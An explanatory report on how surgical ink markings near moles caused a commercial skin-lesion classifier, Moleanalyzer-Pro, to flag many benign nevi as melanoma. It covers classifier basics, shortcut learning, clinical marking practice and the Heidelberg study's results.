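# Surgical ink markings and false melanoma alarms in commercial skin lesion classifiers

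## What does a melanoma classifier do, and how are its errors counted?

A melanoma classifier is a program that takes a magnified photograph of a spot on the skin and returns a number showing how closely the spot resembles skin cancer. Dermatologists can consult it when they are unsure whether to cut out a mole. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested one such program, on sale in Europe as a medical device. They reported in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* that it labelled many harmless moles as melanoma once a doctor had drawn beside them with a surgical pen. This report calls their experiment the Heidelberg study.

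### Moles, melanoma and dermoscopy

A nevus (plural nevi) is a mole, a benign growth of the skin's pigment cells. Melanoma is a cancer of the same cells and the most aggressive skin cancer. *Deep Learning Techniques for the Dermoscopic Differential Diagnosis* (Tognetti, Miracapillo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 330,000 new cases and about 58,000 deaths worldwide in 2022. A melanoma usually starts in the outermost layer of the skin, where doctors call it "in situ", and removing it at that stage nearly always cures the patient. Once it grows deeper, it can reach lymph and blood vessels, and the outlook worsens with depth. An early melanoma can look very much like an odd nevus, and doctors confuse it with nevi more often than with anything else.

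These are reasons to remove suspicious lesions early, but each removal can also do harm. Only a pathologist examining the tissue can settle the diagnosis, and Australian general practitioners are advised to remove the whole suspicious lesion with some normal skin around it, according to Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*. A patient whose mole proves harmless has gone through an unnecessary small operation, a scar and an anxious wait. Needless biopsies also take up time in clinics that are already short of it, which Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues (2020), in *What is AI?*, consider a drawback of any classifier that catches more melanomas by raising more false alarms. Even correctly detecting a melanoma does not always help the patient, since some early melanomas would never have become dangerous and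 nobody can yet tell which.

Dermoscopy lets doctors view or photograph the skin through an illuminated magnifying lens that shows structures below the surface, down to the upper part of the dermis. The picture shows how pigment is arranged in the lesion, such as whether it forms a regular net or whether a blue-grey veil, which can indicate melanoma, covers part of the lesion. Studies cited in *Automated Dermoscopy Image Analysis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (2010) suggest that dermoscopy raises sensitivity by 20 to 30% over the naked eye, but only when the examiner is trained to use it. A dermoscopic picture normally also includes some of the ordinary skin around the lesion and anything on it, such as hairs, a scale or ink.

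### From a picture to a verdict

The program in the Heidelberg study is a convolutional neural network (CNN), an image classifier that learns from labelled pictures which features to use. Older software measured features that engineers had chosen in advance, such as the irregularity of a lesion's border.

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. The first layer of the network holds many small grids of weights, called filters. The network slides each filter across the picture, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as a dark edge. Later layers apply the same operation to the output of earlier ones, and their filters come to respond to textures and larger arrangements. Du‐Harpur and colleagues point out that a filter detects its pattern anywhere in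 the picture. This helps when a mole is off-centre, but it also means that something on the skin beside the mole can affect the result.

The last layer produces one raw number for each possible diagnosis and rescales these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. With just two diagnoses, and raw numbers *m* for melanoma and *b* for benign, the melanoma score is

e^*m* / (e^*m* + e^*b*).

The score is 0.5 when the raw numbers are equal and 0.88 when the melanoma number, *m*, is 2 higher than *b*. Anything that raises *m* relative to *b* raises the score, whether or not a dermatologist would think it relevant.

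Developers set the network's weights by training it on thousands of pictures with known diagnoses. For each picture, they compare the network's score with the diagnosis, compute how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They usually start with a network already trained to sort everyday photographs and train it further on pictures of skin. They also hold back some of the labelled pictures to test the finished network on cases not used in training.

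According to the user manual from FotoFinder (2024), the program's maker, the score measures similarity to malignant lesions, not medical risk. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that seven in ten such patients have cancer. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a lesion counts as malignant. The Heidelberg study used 0.5. The manual likewise labels scores of 0.50 and above "conspicuous", but it also calls for further clarification of scores from 0.21 to 0.49. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but also causes more false alarms.

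### Ten invented lesions

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier calls malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it calls benign. Both depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and random scores would achieve 0.5.

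The table holds four melanomas and six nevi with invented scores. In the right half, every score has gone up by 0.20.

| Lesion | Diagnosis | Score | Verdict at 0.5 | Raised score | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Melanoma | 0.78 | malignant | 0.98 | malignant |
| 2 | Melanoma | 0.74 | malignant | 0.94 | malignant |
| 3 | Melanoma | 0.66 | malignant | 0.86 | malignant |
| 4 | Nevus | 0.55 | malignant (false alarm) | 0.75 | malignant (false alarm) |
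| 5 | Melanoma | 0.46 | benign (missed) | 0.66 | malignant |
| 6 | Nevus | 0.42 | benign | 0.62 | malignant (false alarm) |
| 7 | Nevus | 0.38 | benign | 0.58 | malignant (false alarm) |
| 8 | Nevus | 0.35 | benign | 0.55 | malignant (false alarm) |
| 9 | Nevus | 0.32 | benign | 0.52 | malignant (false alarm) |
| 10 | Nevus | 0.10 | benign | 0.30 | benign |

With the original scores, the classifier catches three of the four melanomas, a sensitivity of 75%, and clears five of the six nevi, a specificity of 83%. The AUC is the fraction of melanoma-nevus pairs in which the melanoma scores higher. This is true of 23 of the 24 pairs, all except lesion 5 against lesion 4, so the AUC is 23/24, or 0.96.

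After the rise, sensitivity is 100% and specificity has fallen to 17%, because only lesion 10 still scores below the threshold. The AUC is unchanged, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking. Real disturbances affect scores less evenly. If lesion 6 had gained 0.30 instead of 0.20, it would have ranked above lesion 5, and the AUC would have dropped to 22/24, or 0.92, with specificity still at 17%. Someone who read only the AUC would see a slightly worse classifier, even though it would have labelled five of the six patients' harmless moles malignant.

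In the evenly raised column, moving the threshold to 0.70 would restore all the original classifications. This works only if the scores for all the images have shifted together and someone has noticed the shift.

### The program on test

FotoFinder Systems, a company in Bad Birnbach, Bavaria, sells the program as Moleanalyzer-Pro. *Man against machine reloaded* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, 2020) describes its network as a modified version of Inception-v4, a general image classifier from Google. The developers had trained the version used in the Heidelberg study on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images with their diagnoses; Miller and colleagues cite a later figure of more than 150,000. The company treats the algorithm as proprietary and has disclosed little about the training images, so outsiders cannot count how many contain ink. Holger Haenssle, the last-named author of the Heidelberg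 study, belonged to the group from industry and universities that built the prototype, so the warning about ink came from people close to the product.

The program did well on ordinary pictures when Haenssle and colleagues tested it on 100 cases of many kinds. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 beforehand, its sensitivity was 95.0% and its specificity 76.7%. The 96 dermatologists in the same test reached 94.1% and 80.4% when they decided on treatment using the dermoscopic picture, a close-up photograph and case notes.

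Results were very different at two clinics in Queensland, where Miller and colleagues ran the program on 373 lesions that experienced doctors had already judged suspicious. It flagged 72 of 114 melanomas (63%) and cleared 139 of 259 other lesions (54%), with an AUC of about 0.6. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, because the doctors had already excluded the easy nevi. The Queensland melanomas were also early, with three quarters in situ. Miller and colleagues suspect that the training pictures suit some populations better than others. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the set of pictures as much as on the program, so the fairest way to measure the effect of ink is to compare the same lesions with and without it.

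Newer models have come closer to the accuracy of the best doctors. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, Anriot and colleagues (2026) tested PanDerm, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data before being adapted to a task), on 1,117 realistic cases. PanDerm gave the right diagnosis 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for experts with more than ten years' experience and 56.7% for an older CNN. When lesions were classified only as benign or malignant, PanDerm had a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for the physicians as a whole, but the experts still had the highest sensitivity (LaGrego, 2026, *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*).

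### What market approval covered

A medical device sold in the European Union must carry a CE mark, which declares that it meets European law. The law in force since 2021, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), sorts devices by risk into Classes I (the lowest), IIa, IIb and III. Makers classify their own devices, as the Finnish regulator Fimea explains, and for software they mainly use the Regulation's Rule 11. The rule, as quoted by the consultancy Johner Institute, puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa, or higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

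The class determines who checks the maker's work. Under guidance from the MDCG (2021), the EU's coordination group for medical devices, the maker must first show that the device conforms. For most classes, a notified body (an inspection organisation appointed by a member state) then assesses the evidence, and it is more involved for higher classes. For an ordinary Class I device, the maker's own declaration is enough.

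Moleanalyzer-Pro has moved up this scale. *Regulatory information*, from NICE, the institute that evaluates treatments and devices for the health service in England, lists version 3.4 as Class I. It also records an objection from the British regulator, which thought the program belonged in Class IIa because a missed diagnosis puts the patient at moderate risk. The objection does not mention false alarms. On 1 August 2023, FotoFinder announced a certificate for Class IIa products in *Safety and Quality at the Highest Level Thanks to MDR Certification*, and said it covers the company's AI-supported dermoscopy software. The Heidelberg group tested the program between August and November 2018, before any of this. The version it tested most likely reached the market under the older Medical Device Directive. The makers of two comparable products, SkinVision and nomela, placed them in Class I under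 that directive.

A CE mark indicates that a device meets general safety and performance requirements for the purpose its maker has stated. It does not require the maker to publish the training images, and the Regulation does not list image faults, such as ink, that skin software must withstand. The stated purpose can also be narrow. In its 2024 manual, FotoFinder offers the program as extra information for a dermatologist considering a biopsy and tells users not to confirm a melanoma diagnosis with it. FotoFinder does not guarantee the accuracy of the score, limits its use to lighter skin because the training images showed only lighter skin, and excludes lesions with markings within 30 mm. This wording dates from five years after the Heidelberg paper, so it does not show what users read in 2018.

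### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the disease and fails when conditions change. Suppose a hospital photographs its melanomas in one room and its nevi in another, where the lamps are yellower. Weights that respond to the yellow tint will reduce the training error just as well as weights that respond to the pigment, and nothing in the training procedure favours the pigment. Testing on held-back pictures does not expose the problem, because those pictures come from the same two rooms. The errors appear when the program moves to a clinic with other lamps. Du‐Harpur and colleagues describe a skin classifier with a reported AUC of 0.91 that correctly diagnosed only 29 of 100 lesions from the ISIC archive, a large public collection of skin pictures to which it had not been exposed. Such a drop shows that part of what the network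 had learned did not carry over to new pictures. The drop alone does not identify the cause, which could be the lighting, the camera, the choice of patients or a mark on the skin.

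## Why do doctors draw on the skin around a mole, and what does the mark reveal?

Doctors draw dots, lines and circles on the skin, called ink markings here, for several practical reasons, some much more closely related to cancer than others. Unlike the effects of a yellow lamp or an unfamiliar camera, ink appears beside one particular mole because somebody put it there, usually after forming an opinion of the mole.

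### Planning a cut

The most obvious reason for a doctor to draw around a mole is to plan its removal. Doctors prefer an excisional biopsy, which removes the whole lesion, for a suspected melanoma because the pathologist can then measure how deep the tumour goes. StatPearls (2024), a reference work for clinicians, lists a surgical pen among the necessary equipment. The doctor draws around the lesion, leaving a margin of normal skin inside the line, then adds a small triangle on either side. This makes an ellipse, ideally three times as long as it is wide, which closes into a thin straight scar without a fold of spare skin at each end. The American College of Physicians (2026), in a course handout, also tells doctors to plan the excision by outlining it with a surgical pen.

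Doctors draw before smaller procedures too. Pickett (2011), in *Shave and Punch Biopsy for Skin Lesions*, describes how to scoop out a pigmented lesion with a curved blade, taking 1 to 3 mm of normal skin with it. Her photographs show a line 2 mm outside the edge of a flat nevus, close enough to fall inside a dermoscopic picture. They also show that the anaesthetic injection has raised the skin into a bump, which is one reason to draw first. A StatPearls entry on skin biopsy adds that lesions, especially red ones, often turn pale when injected, so an unmarked site can be hard to see a minute later.

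In each of these procedures, the doctor marks the skin after deciding to take tissue, and a mole that has been examined and dismissed doesn't need an outline. The mark shows that somebody thought the mole worth removing. That decision is not a diagnosis, and the lesion in Pickett's photographs was benign.

### Finding the right place again

The doctor who takes a biopsy is often not the one who later removes the cancer, and weeks or months can pass in between. By then the wound may have healed into a faint scar among dozens of other spots on the patient's back. *Avoiding Medical Errors in Cutaneous Site Identification*, a literature review, attributes wrong-site surgery (an operation in the wrong place) to such scars, poor records from the referring doctor, and sites that patients cannot see on their own bodies.

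Estimates of how often a biopsy site is hard to identify depend on what researchers count. *A Multistep Approach to Improving Biopsy Site Identification in Dermatology* (Alam, Lee and colleagues, 2014) cites a study in which 9% of 333 consecutive patients could not identify their own biopsy site, and a survey in which 71% of 325 skin surgeons said that at least one in twenty of their patients had this difficulty. Surgeons can usually still find the site. In a nationwide study of 17,076 cases of skin cancer other than melanoma, summarised by Practical Reviews, the site was initially uncertain in only 98 (0.60%), and surgeons resolved 82% of those.

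Doctors still sometimes get the site wrong. Of the 22 dermatologists Alam and colleagues interviewed, 21 reported cases of wrong-site identification, on average one every four years of practice. Provisional figures from NHS England (2026) list 166 wrong-site events between April 2025 and March 2026, including 22 removals or biopsies of the wrong skin lesion. *CORESS Feedback*, a series of confidential reports from surgeons, describes a 56-year-old woman with a suspected skin cancer on her shoulder. The surgeon who had seen her in clinic was on holiday, and a colleague who was running late operated instead. Nobody had marked the site, but somebody had filled in the checklist in advance to save time and recorded it as "marked". The tissue removed was harmless, and the woman needed a second procedure.

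Alam and colleagues asked a panel of skin surgeons which precautions they would recommend. For the consultation before surgery, 82% chose circling or otherwise marking the biopsy site, and 93% chose photographing the marked site for the medical record. A pathologist has usually found cancer by this stage, so the ink in these photographs usually marks a confirmed case. But the photographs show a healing wound, so few would belong in a collection of intact moles.

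Ink also helps doctors tell lesions apart when no surgery is planned. A dermoscopic close-up shows a small patch of skin with no landmarks, and a patient may have forty similar moles. A dot or number beside each mole links the close-up to a wider photograph and to the notes, so that a doctor can compare the same mole months later. The ink wears off the skin but remains in the picture. However, only 16% of the surgeons on the panel would write a number beside each site on the day of an operation when a patient had had several biopsies.

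### Gentian violet

A surgical pen must leave a line that survives disinfection but should eventually fade. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"*, a review of rules against wrong-site surgery, includes photographs of a forearm marked with both an ordinary pen and a permanent marker. Cleaning the skin for surgery washed away the ordinary ink at once and left the permanent ink legible. *Iatrogenic tattoos caused by skin marking pen in a postoperative patient* describes marks that fail to fade, and explains that more visible and persistent inks are also more likely to leave a lasting stain.

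Gentian violet, also known as crystal violet, is the usual compromise. *Supermicrosurgical Vascular Anastomosis* describes it as a synthetic dye with some action against bacteria and fungi. In *Syringe plunger*, Schönauer, Pensato and colleagues (2019) describe it as a greenish-bronze crystal that dissolves poorly in water and very well in alcohol. Its poor solubility in water presumably helps the line survive washing, and its solubility in alcohol makes it easy to put in a pen. *Standard Surgical Skin Markers Should Be Avoided for Intraoperative Vein Graft Marking* reports that most skin markers on sale contain 10% gentian violet in isopropyl alcohol, and that the dye replaced methylene blue as the American standard in the mid-1990s.

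The violet colour makes the line easy for a surgeon to see and for a classifier to detect. Ordinary skin has no such strong violet, so a simple colour filter in an early layer of a CNN can pick it out, whereas recognising a disordered pigment network takes several layers. The ink's appearance varies, though. Sim, Angadi and colleagues (2016) remark in *Assessing clarity and erasability of commercially available pens for surgical site marking* that hospitals seem to choose pens inconsistently. Some makers have also switched to other colourants because of concern that crystal violet may cause cancer.

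### How suspicion gets into the training data

A label proxy is a visible feature of an image that carries information about the diagnosis because someone who suspected that diagnosis added it. An ink marking can become one through ordinary clinical steps.

First, something about the mole makes the doctor suspicious. Pickett lists signs that a photograph can show, such as asymmetry, an irregular border or several colours in one lesion. But doctors also ask whether the mole has changed or itches, and whether the patient or a relative has had melanoma. They look for the "ugly duckling", a mole unlike the patient's others, which nobody can recognise from a close-up of that mole alone. Polesie, Gillstedt and colleagues (2021) also note in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* that feeling a melanoma helps a doctor estimate its thickness before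 surgery.

The doctor then decides to take tissue and marks the lesion. StatPearls also recommends taking good photographs before a biopsy, so the doctor may mark the lesion and photograph it within a few minutes. The ink appears in the photograph only if the doctor draws first.

Next, a pathologist examines the tissue, and the developers who later collect the picture use the pathologist's diagnosis as its label. The doctor's suspicion can influence this examination too, because the request form sent with the tissue should name the suspected diagnosis. In *Basic Principles of Skin Biopsy Optimization in Dermatopathology*, Llamas-Velasco, Rozas-Muñoz and colleagues (2026) explain that mentioning a suspected tumour can lead the laboratory to cut and examine more sections. They report that a good specimen and adequate clinical information together can raise diagnostic certainty from 53% to over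 78%. The effect on moles may be smaller, because that figure covers skin biopsies in general and they consider the suspected diagnosis especially useful for inflammatory disease. Any such effect ties the label a little more closely to the suspicion that led the doctor to mark the skin.

Finally, the network receives the picture and the label, but not the patient's account of a mole that doubled in size over the summer. The violet line may be the only trace of that account in the training data, and it can become a shortcut if it appears with melanoma more often than with nevi. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* offers as a possible explanation for the Heidelberg result that ink may have been more common in the melanoma pictures used for training. Counting the marked pictures of melanomas and nevi in the training data would show whether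 it was.

### A thousand invented lesions

Suppose a training collection holds 100 melanomas and 900 nevi, and doctors marked 60% of the melanomas and 10% of the nevi before taking the photographs. These numbers are invented.

| | Melanoma | Nevus | Total | Share that are melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Unmarked | 40 | 810 | 850 | 4.7% |
| All lesions | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

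Most marked lesions are nevi, because nevi far outnumber melanomas. Even so, 40% of marked lesions are melanomas, compared with about 5% of unmarked ones. A program that used only the mark, calling every marked lesion malignant and every other lesion benign, would have a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.75.

A network's score depends on both the ink and the lesion's appearance. Training pushes the score towards the share of melanomas among similar pictures in the collection. If a mole's appearance alone would give a score of 0.20, the odds of melanoma are 1 to 4. Ink is six times as common beside melanomas as beside nevi (60% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4, and raises the score to 0.60. This is the same as adding 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6, to *m* in the formula for the melanoma score. The score has crossed the threshold of 0.5, although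 the mole's own pixels are unchanged. Without ink, the same mole would score 0.10, because the absence of a mark is mild evidence that no doctor was worried.

This calculation is too simple because it assumes that, among moles with the same diagnosis, ink is unrelated to appearance. Doctors mark moles partly because of how they look. If they marked every mole with an irregular border and no others, a network could learn as much from the border as from the ink. The ink adds information to the extent that the doctor's suspicion came from something outside the picture, or that the doctor judged the mole's appearance better than the network can. A network may still rely on redundant ink, because violet is easier to detect than a subtle irregularity.

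The result also depends on the difference between the two marking rates. In the next table, the collection still has 100 melanomas and 900 nevi, and only the marking rates change.

| Melanomas marked | Nevi marked | Melanoma share, marked lesions | Melanoma share, unmarked lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 40% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 40% | 14% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | (none) |
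| 10% | 30% | 3.6% | 12.5% |

Ink predicts melanoma only if a clinic marks melanomas more often than other lesions. If the clinic marks every lesion, or a random 30%, the ink carries no information about the diagnosis. In the last row, marked lesions are less likely to be melanoma, so a network trained on that collection could learn to lower the score of a marked mole.

Pooling pictures from several clinics can link ink to melanoma even if no doctor singles out suspicious moles for marking. Suppose a surgical clinic contributes 200 lesions, including 80 melanomas, and marks them all, while a screening clinic contributes 800 lesions, including 20 melanomas, and marks none. Within either clinic, the ink cannot distinguish a melanoma from a nevus. In the combined collection, however, 40% of marked lesions are melanomas, compared with 2.5% of unmarked ones. A network trained on these pictures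 could learn to associate violet ink with melanoma because the ink indicates which clinic a picture came from.

If a doctor outlines every mole before photographing it and then uses the program, the outlines raise the melanoma score of every nevus, rather than only one nevus in ten as in the first example.

### When the mark carries little information

Marks that only number or locate lesions are poor evidence that a doctor suspects melanoma. A doctor who puts a dot beside all forty moles on a patient's back has not singled out any of them as suspicious. An ellipse drawn for an excision is more informative, because the doctor has decided to cut. Both marks are violet, and a network that has learned to respond to the colour may not distinguish them. The more harmless moles in a collection have routine dots beside them, the weaker the association between violet and melanoma.

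The mark should also be a weaker proxy for melanoma in a collection where every lesion went to a pathologist. Doctors found all of those lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, so their concern no longer distinguishes melanomas from nevi. It distinguishes them best in a mixed collection, where many of the nevi are moles that nobody considered removing and that were labeled based on an expert's opinion or years without change.

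Doctors find some biopsied lesions more suspicious than others. According to Pickett, a punch or superficial shave biopsy can be suitable in selected cases where the suspicion of melanoma is low, while a strongly suspicious lesion should be removed whole where possible. A punch uses a circular blade and needs little drawing, whereas an elliptical excision needs a full outline. So even in a collection where every lesion was biopsied, the amount of ink could reflect how concerned the doctor was.

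Polesie and colleagues faced a version of this problem in Gothenburg when they trained a CNN to distinguish melanoma in situ from invasive melanoma, which has grown deeper. They used ordinary close-up photographs instead of dermoscopy and did not exclude pictures with surgical markings. The 1,551 pictures showed 819 in situ and 732 invasive tumours. On 300 test pictures, the network had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.81 for the combined judgement of seven dermatologists.

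They knew of the Heidelberg result and considered whether ink could have affected their own. They thought ink was probably less of a problem for them, because their collection contained no benign lesions and every tumour in it needed excision. They saw a theoretical risk that doctors outline thick, alarming melanomas more often than in situ ones, but they did not believe that dermatologists who have already decided to remove a lesion are more likely to mark it if it is invasive.

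That is a reasonable judgement from people who do this work, but they give no count of marked pictures in the two groups. When the task is to tell invasive from in situ melanoma, rather than melanoma from nevus, a mark that only shows a doctor suspected melanoma no longer helps. The mark's position still might, because Polesie and colleagues recommend planning the first excision differently for the two kinds of tumour. For a suspected in situ melanoma, they recommend an adequate margin from the start, so that no second operation is needed. For a suspected invasive melanoma, the surgeon may choose a narrower margin, because a wider excision will follow anyway. If doctors draw those margins before the photograph is taken, the distance between the line and the tumour could indicate which kind they suspect, even if they mark every lesion. Cropping could add to the difference, because Polesie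 and colleagues cropped their pictures until little surrounding skin remained, and a line close to the tumour is more likely to stay in the picture than one further away.

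## What happened when the same moles were scored with and without ink?

The Heidelberg dermatologists noticed the effect by chance. Patients with many moles return at intervals so that a doctor can photograph the moles again and look for changes. Moleanalyzer-Pro labeled some moles malignant in new photographs that had surgical ink at the edge, although the moles had hardly changed since the earlier photographs.

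This observation was weak evidence on its own. Between two visits, a mole can change slightly, the skin can tan, and the clinic can replace its camera. A doctor may also draw beside a mole because it looks a little different from last time, which would partly justify a higher score. To isolate the effect of the ink, the group needed two pictures of the same mole, taken one after the other, with the ink as the only deliberate change. The group published the experiment in *JAMA Dermatology* in October 2019 as *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*.

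### Three pictures of each lesion

The program scored 390 pictures, three each of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas: one unmarked, one with ink beside the lesion, and one cropped.

For the nevi, a doctor photographed the mole, drew beside it on the patient's skin with a gentian violet surgical pen and photographed it again. These paired images show the same lesion and differ only in the ink, as far as two photographs taken by hand can. If the group had instead compared marked nevi from some patients with unmarked nevi from others, the marked ones might have looked worse even without the ink. Every nevus received ink, whatever it looked like, so the presence of ink was unrelated to the diagnosis, and a perfect classifier would have given both photographs the same score.

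Doctors have usually cut out a melanoma by the time a pathologist confirms it, so nobody can draw beside it and photograph it again. The group therefore used Photoshop to add ink to pictures of 23 confirmed melanomas.

For the third set, they cropped the pictures of all 130 lesions by hand, removing the border with the ink and leaving mainly the lesion.

The same trained network scored all three sets. The experiment used a threshold of 0.5, but NICE's *Digital technologies for the detection of melanoma* (2022) notes that Moleanalyzer-Pro gives doctors no threshold for deciding on a biopsy or excision. A false alarm in the Heidelberg study therefore means that a nevus scored above 0.5, not that anyone operated.

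### Was digital ink a fair substitute?

Digital ink drawn on a photograph may not look quite like real ink on skin, which spreads along fine creases and reflects the lamp's light. To check whether this mattered, the group compared the scores of three versions of each of 20 nevi. The mean score was 0.15 without ink, 0.52 with real ink and 0.59 with digital ink.

The difference between real and digital ink was not statistically significant (P = .78). If the two kinds of ink had the same average effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 78% of such samples. A test on 20 nevi can easily miss a moderate difference, so the check shows that digital ink has broadly the same effect as real ink, but not that the two are interchangeable.

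Digital ink does not affect the main result, which concerns specificity. Specificity is calculated only from benign lesions, and all 107 nevi in the main experiment had real ink. Digital ink affects only the sensitivity and the AUC.

### From 17 false alarms to 58

Nevi scored an average of 0.16 without ink (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.22) and 0.54 with it (0.46 to 0.62). After cropping, the average was 0.03. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Smaller samples give wider intervals.

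The next table gives the results at the threshold of 0.5, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Unmarked | With ink | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 84.1% (76.0–89.8%) | 45.8% (36.7–55.2%) | 97.2% (92.1–99.0%) |
| False alarms among 107 nevi | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 95.7% (79–99.2%) | 100% (85.7–100%) | 100% (85.7–100%) |
| Missed melanomas among 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

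Without ink, a specificity of 84.1% means that the program cleared 90 of the 107 nevi and raised false alarms for the other 17. With ink, it cleared only 49 of the same nevi, so the markings would have led to 41 more false alarms.

With ink, the false-positive rate, the share of nevi that caused false alarms, rose from 15.9% to 54.2%. The Heidelberg paper describes this as an increase of "approximately 40%", rounding the difference of 38.3 percentage points. In relative terms, the rate more than tripled. *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (Sutton, 2019), a news report for doctors, stated that ink had increased the rate "to around 40%", which understates the actual rate of 54.2%.

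### Could two photographs differ this much anyway?

Two photographs of the same mole are never identical. The doctor may hold the lens at a slightly different angle or press harder on the skin, which may change the score. Some of the 107 nevi would probably have been classified differently in a second photograph even if no ink had been added.

The published totals show that chance cannot explain the overall change. If all 17 nevi that caused false alarms without ink still did so with it, then 41 nevi switched from benign to malignant and none switched back. If ink had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of all 41 going the same way would be about one in a trillion. The least favourable assumption is that all 17 original false alarms disappeared and 58 other nevi replaced them. Even then, a split at least as uneven as 58 to 17 would occur by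 chance only a few times in a million. The group reports P < .001 for the fall in specificity.

A later experiment at the same clinic measured how much the scores vary without added ink. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues took 2,744 dermoscopic pictures of 385 lesions, turning the camera in 90-degree steps and switching between two magnifications. They scored the pictures with a newer version of Moleanalyzer-Pro. Between pictures of the same lesion, the score differed by 0.102 on average, and the verdict changed 7.5% of the time.

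At that rate of 7.5%, about 8 of the 107 Heidelberg nevi would have changed verdict on a second photograph, some in each direction. With ink, at least 41 did. The mean score also rose by 0.38, almost four times the ordinary change that Zimmermann and colleagues measured. If anything, this comparison understates the difference, because increases and decreases can cancel out in the mean but not in their figure. They also included changes of rotation and magnification, and found that pictures agreed most closely when they simply repeated the photograph. But their program was a newer version and about a fifth of their lesions were malignant, so the 7.5% is only a rough guide to the 2018 experiment.

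Retraining the network also had much less effect than ink. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021), a study of the measuring scales that some cameras print on the picture, used a version trained on more than 150,000 images. It again included 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, under the same trial registration number, so these were probably the same lesions. On pictures without a scale, the newer version detected 20 melanomas and raised 13 false alarms, compared with 22 and 17 for the version in the ink experiment. The update thus changed the number of false alarms by 4, whereas ink changed it by 41.

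### Some scores jumped and others stayed put

An average rise of 0.38 could mean that every nevus's score rose by about 0.38, as in the invented table, or that some scores rose by almost a full point and the rest hardly at all. A higher threshold can fully correct the problem only if the rise is even.

The published figures suggest the second pattern. Without ink, the mean nevus score was 0.16, as was the share of nevi above the threshold (17 of 107). With ink, both figures were 0.54, and after cropping, both were 0.03. The mean and the share match when nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, because the scores then add up to roughly the number of flagged nevi. Middling scores on either side of the threshold could also balance out by coincidence, but that is less likely to happen three times. So ink probably raised the scores of about 41 nevi from near 0 to near 1 and left most of the others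 about the same.

One nevus illustrated in the paper scored 0.001 unmarked, 0.981 with ink and 0.001 again after cropping. On the scale in FotoFinder's 2024 manual, it would have gone from the lowest band to the highest and back. The manual defines its score as similarity to several kinds of skin cancer, including basal cell carcinoma, so these bands fit the melanoma score of the 2018 experiment only loosely, but the exact boundaries matter little when a score moves across almost the whole scale.

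The formula for the melanoma score implies that at a score of 0.001, the network's raw number for melanoma, *m*, was about 6.9 lower than its raw number for benign, *b*. At 0.981, *m* was about 3.9 higher. The ink therefore raised *m* relative to *b* by nearly 11, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by roughly 50,000. In the invented collection of a thousand lesions, ink multiplied the odds by only six, which would have raised this nevus's score from 0.001 to 0.006.

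The score is not a probability of cancer, and a network can give extreme scores on moderate evidence. The factor of 50,000 therefore doesn't imply that doctors had marked almost no nevi in the training pictures, as it would if the score were a true probability. The group presumably chose this nevus because it shows the effect clearly, so few other scores are likely to have changed as much. Still, the example shows that ink on the surrounding skin can reverse the network's rating of a thoroughly ordinary mole, even one it had rated benign with great confidence.

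The totals imply that between 41 (46%) and 58 (64%) of the 90 nevi that the program cleared without ink became false alarms with ink. The true figure is probably near the lower end, because there is little reason to expect ink to lower the score of a nevus that was already above 0.5.

### The melanomas and the ranking

The melanomas already scored close to the maximum without ink. Their mean score was 0.94 without ink (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.00) and 1.00 with it (0.99 to 1.00). The program detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with digital ink, so the rise in sensitivity from 95.7% to 100% reflects a single melanoma.

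Twenty-three melanomas are also too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. When a classifier detects all *n* melanomas in a sample, the lower end of the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval, is *n*/(*n* + 3.84). With 23 melanomas this is 23/26.84, or 85.7%, which matches the published figure, so the result is compatible with a program that misses one melanoma in seven. The higher sensitivity with ink is not a benefit in any case, because a program that called every lesion malignant would also reach 100%.

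The AUC fell from 0.969 without ink to 0.922 with ink, a much smaller drop than in specificity. The 107 nevi and 23 melanomas form 2,461 pairs of one nevus and one melanoma. These AUC values mean that the nevus scored higher than the melanoma in about 76 pairs without ink and about 192 with ink. Most marked nevi still scored lower than most marked melanomas, even though more than half of the marked nevi scored above 0.5.

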